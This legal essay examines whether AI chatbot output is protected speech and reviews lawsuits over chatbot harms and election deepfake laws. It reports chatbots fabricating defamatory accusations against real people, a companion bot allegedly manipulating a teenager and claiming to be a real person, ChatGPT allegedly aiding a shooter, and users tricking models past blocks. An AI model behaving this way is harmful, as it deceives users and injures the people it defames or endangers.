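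Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that nothing in existing law rules out speech rights for sufficiently complex AI. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues by contrast that current law protects only human speakers within American jurisdiction, and protects corporations only through the humans who make them up. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the foreign affiliates of an American organization, operating abroad, had no First Amendment rights. Salib's argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes, just as a non-American novelist in Lisbon has no First Amendment rights however brilliant she is.

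The developer has a better claim to First Amendment protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment covers video games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo extended this reasoning to bots in 2019, and Volokh, Lemley and Henderson suggested in 2023 that AI output is often its creator's speech.

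Salib thinks the comparison with games fails. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, wants to say something about tyranny. Any random events in the game have to fit that message, or the designer stops communicating it. The maker of a bot that reposts praise of one politician also chooses the message in advance. A company building a general chatbot, however, wants a system that can write about anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though Salib supposes nobody at OpenAI had anything to say about that beetle. A chatbot also hasn't malfunctioned if it says its favorite member of the Beatles is one its makers dislike.

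Developers shape their models after the initial training. They may have people rate sample answers, so that the model learns to be civil and helpful, or train it further on a small set of documents. Salib argues that these methods instill values or style rather than a message. He compares them to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother cannot stand, nobody would attribute the remark to the mother.

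Salib wrote this before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, and that decision makes his argument harder to sustain. He looks for a particular message that the creator wants to send. But Kagan wrote that the Boston parade organizers in *Hurley* kept their rights although they admitted almost everyone and had no "particularized message," and that excluding a few categories is as much an editorial choice as including a few. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse to write racial slurs has made that kind of choice. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and a judge could treat it much as the majority treated Facebook's written standards. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because a developer can filter a model's replies before anyone sees them, and a parent cannot do that with a child's speech.

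*Moody* mainly supports developers' decisions about what to exclude. If a state ordered a company to let its chatbot write slurs, the company could rely on the case directly. Its claim to First Amendment protection is weaker for a particular reply that nobody at the company foresaw. Most of Garcia's case was about the absence of limits, which leaves Character Technologies less editorial judgment to defend. The company could still argue that letting fictional characters speak freely was itself a choice.

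Companies also have a practical reason to hesitate before calling chatbot output their own speech. Doing so would make it harder to deny authorship in a defamation suit such as *Walters v. OpenAI* or to invoke Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content other people provide.

### The user as speaker

Sunstein bases protection partly on the person who uses the tool. He reasons that if the government bans a text someone produced by prompting an AI, it is regulating a person, and it is irrelevant that a machine generated the words. EFF, a digital rights group, similarly told the court in *Garcia* that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users, and that judges overlook those choices when they picture a talking robot.

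Salib replies that people prompt a chatbot to get something they have not thought of. When one person asks another a question, the answer is not the asker's speech, and he sees no reason to treat a chatbot's answer differently.

Both are right about different uses. A candidate who gives a chatbot ten points, rejects two drafts, edits the third and delivers it as a speech has spoken, just as if a staff member had written it. When a teenager asks a chatbot whether it loves him, only the question is his speech. Many uses fall between these, and a court would have to consider how much the person contributed and whether they adopted the result. The user's claim will therefore matter most in disputes over things people make with AI and then publish, such as political deepfakes. It did little to help Character Technologies, because the dispute was over replies that Setzer received.

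### The listener

A claim based on the listener's right to receive speech does not require identifying an author. That right rests mainly on two cases in which the audience won regardless of the speaker's rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned communist propaganda sent through the mail during the Cold War. Justice William Brennan observed in a concurrence that the recipients would have had difficulty asserting the senders' rights, because the senders were foreign governments, but that the recipients had First Amendment claims of their own. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. It reasoned that although the pharmacists' motive was commercial, a consumer's interest in the information could be "as keen, if not keener by far" than the same person's interest in urgent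 political debate.

An obvious objection is that human beings wrote the propaganda and the advertisements. Dobson Santiago answers that neither result depended on the speaker having a claim. He notes that the ruling about Blackie denied rights to a cat and did not consider whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had rights. He would have courts ask whether the output carried meaning for the person who received it, which is an easier question than whether the machine spoke. On this view, chatbot conversations would nearly always be covered.

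Salib accepts that people have a constitutional interest in reading what a chatbot writes. He disagrees with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson mostly about how much protection follows. He distinguishes speech itself, the core of what the First Amendment protects, from things that merely help people speak, such as listening, theaters and loudspeakers. Courts treat laws about the second group more leniently, and he would put AI output there, which would give lawmakers considerable but not unlimited freedom to regulate it.

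Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, wants that freedom because he expects laws against dangerous output to need a margin of error. A law against model output that explains how to make the nerve agent VX might survive strict scrutiny. But people can often trick a model into producing something close to what its developer has blocked, so an effective rule might also have to cover less dangerous chemicals, such as tear gas or rat poison. Under strict scrutiny, a court could well reject that margin as broader than necessary. The test for incitement would be even harder to meet, because it requires intent, and a model usually produces dangerous output against its developer's wishes.

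A law's usefulness does not normally settle which test applies, although the majority in *Paxton*, the Texas age-verification case, reasoned partly from consequences. A larger problem for Salib is that his own explanation of the lenient tests does not fit the laws he wants to save. He says courts go easier on a noise ordinance than on a ban on punk rock because the ordinance does not single out an idea and leaves musicians other ways to play. A rule about which subjects a chatbot may discuss does single out ideas, though it helps Salib that the same information remains available in books.

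The precedents on listeners' rights are also mixed. The recipients won in *Lamont*. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court acknowledged American professors' interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not admit to the country, but ruled against them, largely because Congress has broad power over immigration. The government has no comparable power over what a chatbot may say to an American at home, so *Lamont* looks like the closer case, at least for a law aimed at disfavored opinions. EFF warns that if the First Amendment did not apply, officials could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Salib's lenient tests would still give a judge some basis for blocking such a ban, but a less certain one than strict scrutiny.

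Sunstein thinks existing law lets the government fairly easily regulate AI output that belongs to an established low-value category, such as threats or defamation. Salib objects that those categories depend on what the speaker knew or intended. A threat, for example, requires at least recklessness about whether the words are threatening. Neither theory yet explains whose state of mind counts when a model writes the threat. It could be the developer's, but a developer usually knows only that some small fraction of replies will go wrong. Courts would have to decide whether that knowledge amounts to recklessness about a particular sentence.

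Relying on the listener's right also risks blocking regulation and lawsuits. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law. Dobson Santiago warns that if every rule affecting a chatbot's words triggered demanding scrutiny, plaintiffs like Garcia would always lose. The recipients in *Lamont* sued for themselves, but in *Garcia*, Character Technologies invoked its users' rights against the mother of one of them. Goldman, who opposes the ruling, admits to being uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly harmed by it.

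### Design and content

Conway let the case proceed without deciding whether chatbot output is speech. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Her examples of defects included the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Product liability law makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, and courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products.

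The distinction worked well in an earlier case. Omegle, a video chat site, paired strangers at random, and a girl sued after it matched her with an adult who abused her. In 2022 a federal court in Oregon held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the alleged defect was in the matching, which happened before anyone said anything.

A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, Dobson Santiago writes, but a system built to keep a lonely teenager talking through manipulative messages is defective in what it tells him. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical. He argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app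 could not be defective for lacking them. That argument is now much weaker, because five weeks after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld the Texas age-verification law in *Paxton*. The ruling concerned sexual material, which was part of Garcia's complaint.

Some of the claims are easier to sort by asking what the company would have to change. It could add age checks, a reporting button or a daily time limit without changing what its characters say. These are design changes in the ordinary sense, though even they can restrict access to speech. But if the complaint is that a character insisted it was a real person, or stayed in its role when a user talked about dying, the only remedy is different words. A judge who calls the character's words a design defect is relying on a label, which the justices refused to do in *Chiles*, the counseling case.

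A claim about words may still succeed. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI offered characters described as licensed therapists. Goldman thinks this was closer to gameplay than to marketing, but if a jury saw it as misleading marketing, the company would have little protection. For claims that depend on the dialogue itself, the court would have to apply First Amendment scrutiny and weigh the protection of speech against the protection of children. Judges also disagree about the starting point. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that "addictive" was largely another word for engaging and that expression does not lose protection by being effective.

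### Blocking and recommending in San Jose

In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, divided a single product in a different way. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors a feed personalized with their data unless a parent consents, and it limits such feeds to one hour a day by default. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, sought a preliminary injunction. A trade association's earlier challenge had failed partly because the Ninth Circuit wanted details about each company's feed, so the companies sued separately and submitted declarations from their engineers. Davila used those declarations against them.

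PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose* (2026) sets out Davila's reasoning. Each platform first removes posts that break its community rules. Davila found that step expressive because people wrote the rules, which reflect moral judgments. Software then ranks the remaining posts by a score that combines estimates of how likely a user is to like each one, comment on it or watch it to the end. He found no message in the ranking. The resulting feed, he wrote, "is merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests."

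The companies answered that engineers make expressive choices when they decide what the software should aim for. Davila disagreed, reasoning that a platform that promotes whatever it expects a user to find interesting has not chosen what to convey, because the user's behavior determines the content. He also rejected the argument that the law violates users' right to receive information, since it removes no posts and minors can still search for any of them.

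Mike Masnick attacked the ruling on his site Techdirt in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), whose full headline adds that recommending speech is not protected. The American Enterprise Institute argued that Davila had read *Moody* narrowly and exploited questions the justices had left open. That description is fair, but the justices did leave those questions open, and judges in cases against Meta in the District of Columbia and TikTok in New York had already relied on the same reservation. Davila's ruling is easier to criticize where he borrowed from Justice Alito's concurrence, which only three justices supported, to describe the feeds as passive carriers of other people's speech. *Is an algorithmic feed 'speech'?* (Baughman, 2026) reports another objection, that judges should not decide which methods of delivering speech are expressive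 enough to deserve protection.

A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could borrow the image of the mirror and argue that a company chose no message if it tuned its model to say whatever keeps each user talking. But Davila's reasoning depended on software that ranks posts without understanding what they say, and a language model works on the content of the conversation and writes new sentences. His answer to the right-to-receive argument is also hard to apply to chatbots. A teenager who loses a personalized feed can still find every post in it, but a reply that a chatbot never writes is not available anywhere else. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring asks whether products that both select and create content could lose Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection together.

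The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. He refused again that month to block the law, Law360 reported. The companies then went to the Ninth Circuit. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026), by Aaron Mackey of EFF, describes his group's argument there that the law infringes teenagers' own rights by keeping recommended posts from them. California's attorney general told the court in October that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The appeal still appeared undecided on November 6, when Rijo wrote about it in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (2026).

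### Injury suits against OpenAI

The next ruling on chatbot output may come from lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on the timing, location and weapon (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Reese Gourley, a survivor, also sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

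Joshi's complaint makes a different design argument from Garcia's. It alleges that the conversations as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to recognize an imminent plan to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was not properly designed to do so, News From The States reported. A duty to detect such threats and alert a person would require OpenAI to analyze users' messages, which raises privacy problems, but it would not dictate what ChatGPT writes. A claim that the answers themselves helped the gunman, however, concerns content. OpenAI could reply that the same facts are available elsewhere, and the exception for speech that forms part of a crime would be difficult to apply to a company that did not know a crime was coming.

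In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, and it also raised the First Amendment. In October, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported the widow's response that free speech does not shield the company's conduct. Her wording treats providing ChatGPT as conduct, as Conway's order had treated Character.AI as a product. The judge can avoid the constitutional question by agreeing with OpenAI that it owed no duty, and courts generally prefer to decide cases on nonconstitutional grounds when they can.

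Florida itself is seeking more than damages. In September 2026, the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without guardrails from third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The suit accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence. If the listener's right applies, the request about minors is the more vulnerable one. It would block harmless uses, such as help with algebra, along with dangerous ones, and *Brown* struck down a California law that barred the sale of violent video games to minors. The request about development is harder to classify. Testing a model before release looks like safety regulation of conduct, but if the guardrails specify what the model may discuss, OpenAI can argue that they regulate content.

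California's state courts have coordinated roughly a dozen wrongful-death and product-liability suits against OpenAI before one trial judge in San Francisco, as *In re ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. A ruling by that judge on whether ChatGPT's replies are speech would affect all of the suits, and the losing side could ask a California appeals court to review it.

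## Walters v. OpenAI and false statements about people

A court can hear a defamation suit over a chatbot's output without first deciding whether the output is speech, because the First Amendment does not protect defamation even when a person writes it. But liability also depends on who made the false statement and whether they were at fault, and Lyons (2026) notes in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that a chatbot complicates both questions. The first suit to raise them appears to have been *Walters v. OpenAI*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

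### The invented lawsuit

On May 3, 2023, journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had supplied, the ABA Journal reported. After more prompting, it described a different case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

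According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT's output described Walters as the foundation's former treasurer and chief financial officer, who had spent its funds on himself and altered bank statements to hide it. ChatGPT also produced the full text of a legal complaint. There was no such case, and Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had never held either post.

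Riehl was on the foundation's board and soon suspected a mistake. He confirmed within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI a month later.

The Georgia court at first refused to dismiss the suit and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On May 19, 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She gave three grounds, each enough on its own to defeat the claim.

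### Meaning, fault and damages

Cason held first that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses," and he knew that the version he was using had a knowledge cutoff before the lawsuit he was asking about.

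This ground will rarely help defendants if it depends on what Riehl knew, since few users sit on the board of the organization they are asking about. But if it depends on the warnings, it covers nearly every user. Eric Goldman, whose post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length, observes that such suits are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat them. AEI saw a benefit in the outcome because it rewards companies for admitting their products' flaws.

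In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Volokh had argued against giving disclaimers that effect. A newspaper that calls a man a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that it might be wrong, and a person who repeats a rumor can be liable even though everyone knows rumors are unreliable. AI companies also advertise their models' high scores on bar exams, which encourages people to trust the answers. Volokh's argument is more persuasive for an ordinary user than for Riehl, who did not believe the output.

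Cason's second ground was that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he had not rebutted an OpenAI expert who called its efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading." Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard, so smaller competitors may find the same test harder to meet.

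As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court threw out a libel verdict that an Alabama official had won over errors in a civil rights advertisement. The justices wanted people to be able to criticize officials without risking ruin over an honest mistake. Later cases extended the rule from public officials to public figures. Spite alone does not prove actual malice, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits.

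Walters denied that he was a public figure for this purpose. He argued that nobody had been debating embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented the accusation, and that a defendant should not be able to create the controversy that protects it. Cason disagreed, citing Walters's prominence and the size of his radio audience.

Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings proved malice. He compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway, and he quoted Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth." Cason concluded instead that the warnings and OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed that the company had not been reckless.

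The third ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him. He could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Juries may sometimes presume damages without proof of loss, but because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest, he would have needed to prove actual malice to recover those too.

### Whose knowledge counts

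Both negligence and actual malice assume that someone could have checked or doubted a statement before publishing it. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor. Nobody at OpenAI saw the sentences about Walters before Riehl did. The company's staff knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, but they did not know it had done so about Walters.

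If a company's general knowledge that its chatbot makes errors amounted to actual malice, every false statement the chatbot produced about a senator would meet that standard, and *Sullivan* would protect the company less than it protects a careless blogger. If only knowledge of the particular falsehood counts, companies face little risk of liability for falsehoods that nobody reports to them. Laws aimed at the suppliers of image tools face a similar problem.

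Volokh thinks that if a company learns from a complaint that its software is spreading a false statement, and takes no reasonable steps to stop it from recurring, that inaction would probably prove actual malice. This approach fits existing law well because it identifies both a falsehood and people who knew of it. But a model can repeat the accusation in new words or make a different accusation about the same person, and a court would have to decide how much the original complaint covered. A company might respond by blocking every answer that mentions the person. That would also suppress true reports, so a corrupt official could use a complaint to hide real misconduct.

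Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence, and Volokh suggests borrowing an approach from product liability for their claims. A plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the falsehood, such as software that checks whether a quotation or web address is real. Walters lacked this kind of evidence. Because the test concerns the company's choices before release, it does not matter that no employee saw the false statement.

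Volokh is unsure whether courts should accept the design approach. In a blog post, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he warns that juries are poor at judging between technical experts and that legal costs would hurt new companies more than OpenAI. A reporter can take extra care over one story about a private person, but a model probably cannot tell reliably who counts as a public figure. Its developer might therefore make its answers about officials more cautious as well, which *Sullivan* was meant to prevent. In favor of liability, he quotes Justice Byron White, who observed that other businesses must pay for the damage they cause.

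### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, centers his case against Google on the claim that it had notice of its chatbot's false statements about him. In December 2023 he complained on X that the chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him about it and later resigned, writing that she had tried to help him without success. He wrote to Google in July and August 2025, and its legal department received the letters.

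Starbuck sued Google that October for $15 million. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google's spokesman said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023. But all 22 statements in the suit date from after the letters. They include accusations that Starbuck raped a minor, harassed an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

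On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Her opinion (Adams 2026) leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the motion that it can. Google also did not invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Volokh argues that Section 230 would not help, since a chatbot's maker is responsible for text that its own program composes.

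Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the chatbot's own output, which he alleges included admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI's statements about Google after spending most of his complaint arguing that the AI lies. Google also suggested that he had manipulated the chatbot into producing these admissions.

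Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. She wrote that the chatbot might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, an easier test than the one federal judges apply.

The theory is likely to do worse once there is evidence. A language model can make up a plausible confession as easily as a criminal record, and its description of its maker's motives may not be based on any record of them. Google's logs and testimony from its engineers would be much better evidence of how many people saw the statements and whether anyone designed the system to smear Starbuck. To win, he would still have to prove that particular people at Google acted with actual malice.

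The letters to Google are stronger evidence. Neither side had shown them to Adams, but she inferred that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could correct them. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams replied that a team manages such a product and that the law has not settled whose knowledge counts.

Adams also explained why *Walters* did not decide the matter. Cason had ruled on a full record that included proof of the warnings Riehl saw, while nobody had yet shown what warnings Google's users received. Delaware law does not require that a reader believed the statement. And Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he warned Google first.

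James Keene's suit against Google in federal court in Illinois could test the notice theory more directly. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized his story. He alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint the next month, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

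### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, can point to lost business. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. Former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company says that Google's AI made up the lawsuit and that the sources it cited did not support the claim. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports.

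These readers apparently believed what they read and acted on it, so the first and third grounds in *Walters* would be hard to apply. Fault is still an open question. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business, the company may need to prove only negligence, and the mismatch between the summary and its sources would help it do so. A program that compares a sentence with the page it cites is a fairly modest alternative design.

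No court appears to have reached those questions yet. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had asked too late and sent the case back to Minnesota state court, The Volokh Conspiracy reported.

### One reader at a time

Showing a false statement to a single reader is enough for defamation, so Google cannot defend itself by saying that each answer went to one person. Someone defamed by a newspaper can buy a copy, demand a correction and expect many of the same readers to see it. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the person it describes may never learn of a false one. Usually only the company has records of who received which answer.

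Retraction, the traditional remedy, is hard to apply here. Walters did not request one, and the only known reader already knew that the story was false. In Starbuck's case, Google would have to correct 22 statements, and perhaps others that he has never seen, and it would first have to identify the people who read them.

Scale also affects how courts assess fault. If a service answers a billion questions a day and one answer in a million defames somebody, it defames a thousand people a day, even though it is extremely reliable by ordinary standards. A court may find that the company was careful if it judges the system as a whole, and will find that no employee knew about the statement if it judges each one separately. Most of the thousand would then have no claim, however serious the accusation. If they could all sue, the company would have to defend every case, including the weak ones, which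 is why Volokh takes the total cost of liability seriously even though he thinks existing law supports some claims.

### German injunctions

German courts have avoided much of this difficulty by ordering companies to stop making false claims. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, falsely posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government funding. Because the exchange was public, Campact found it and went to the Hamburg Regional Court, which issued a preliminary injunction on September 23, 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI must now ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. The court found that it had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains.

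German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, so Campact did not have to show what anyone at xAI knew. A comparable order is much harder to get in the United States, because judges there are reluctant to forbid speech before a final ruling that it is false. The German approach suits a company that did not know about the falsehood, since it can correct the system without paying for an error it could not have foreseen. But the injunction gives Campact no compensation, and this remedy helps only people who discover what the chatbot wrote about them. xAI also bears the risk that a reworded version of the false statement will appear later.

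A Munich court went further in 2026, ruling preliminarily that Google is liable for false statements in AI Overviews. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* (Belanger, 2026) reports that two publishers had found summaries linking them to scams. The official text (Gesetze Bayern, 2026) lists the statements that Google may not repeat, including claims that one publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and kept demanding money from people who had already paid. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

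## Election deepfake laws in California, Minnesota and Montana

A candidate can sue over a defamatory deepfake, but the election is usually over before a court decides the case. To act sooner, California, Minnesota and Montana have passed laws that ban deceptive synthetic media in the months before a vote or require labels on it. Federal judges have blocked the California and Montana laws, at least for the people who sued. Minnesota can still enforce its law because courts have turned away the first challengers without deciding whether it is constitutional.

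### The Harris video

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," released a mock presidential campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of her voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says Joe Biden taught her to hide her "total incompetence." Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video on X the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

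California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On September 17 he signed two, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

AB 2839 bars people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" content in the 120 days before a California election if it shows candidates doing or saying things they did not and is "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Materially deceptive content is digitally made or altered audio or video that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." The law also covers fakes of election officials and voting machines that would undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who receives the content may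 sue the person who posted or reposted it. Satirists can avoid liability by stating that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," but the statement must be in type so large that it would often fill the screen.

Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked the law two weeks after Newsom signed it. In August 2025 he ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who shares political satire (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

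California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws. *Alvarez*, the stolen-valor case, distinguished defamation and fraud from mere lies because they cause a recognized harm. AB 2839 requires only predicted harm, whereas fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost something as a result. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but any recipient of a deepfake can sue under AB 2839.

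Mendez overstated the contrast with defamation, since libel juries can sometimes presume damages. His point about who can sue is stronger. A candidate's supporters could sue people who shared a joke about the candidate, and the legal bills would discourage others even if every suit failed.

Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and cited the faked call in Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that California had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. He listed several, including suits for defamation and invasion of privacy under existing law, a ban limited to lies about when and where to vote, a right to sue limited to the candidates harmed, and public education.

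He also found the law viewpoint-based because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A legislature could fix this by covering flattering fakes too, but the law would then restrict more speech, and it would still face strict scrutiny because it would regulate speech based on its subject.

California defended the satire label as a disclosure rule like those in campaign finance law. Mendez answered that laws compelling noncommercial speech also face strict scrutiny, and that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." He could not uphold the label requirement by striking only its size rule, because the remaining law would have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive.

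He also considered the law too vague because nobody can know in advance what will harm a candidate. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please that candidate's base and anger other voters. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that had prompted the lawsuit.

Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs and binds only the state's attorney general, secretary of state and people working with them. It does not stop a private recipient from suing under AB 2839. A judge hearing such a suit would probably find Mendez's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

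### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 requires platforms with at least a million users in California to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content and to answer each report within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, the platforms must remove reported fakes of candidates within 72 hours, along with copies and near-copies. Over a longer period, they must label other fakes as "manipulated" and "not authentic." Candidates, officials and public prosecutors can ask a court to enforce these duties. The law exempts satire but does not define it.

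Mendez struck this law down because it conflicts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, and he did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed some posts took on more legal risk than one that removed none. Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith or give users tools to block it, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. It does not protect the person who wrote the post, so it did not help Kohls challenge AB 2839.

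Deciding whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's decision, so a law that lets a candidate sue a platform for leaving a post up treats the platform as the publisher. "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," Judge Mendez said from the bench, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). He then made the ruling permanent.

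The legislature should have expected this result. The first draft of AB 2655 included a promise not to affect Section 230 rights, but legislators deleted it within weeks, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom is a conservative legal group that represents the video site Rumble. According to the brief, Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand. To comply, they would have to know what at least 866 candidates had and had not said, and make each decision within three days. A platform in that position has a strong incentive to remove anything doubtful, including genuine recordings that a candidate finds embarrassing.

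California appealed in September 2025, and Rumble and the other plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. The plaintiffs also ask it to strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment, but the judges can avoid that question by agreeing with Mendez about Section 230. If they do, Congress could change the result by amending Section 230.

### Minnesota

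Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. It defines a deepfake as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never happened. Since 2024, the disseminator must also have known that the item was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was one.

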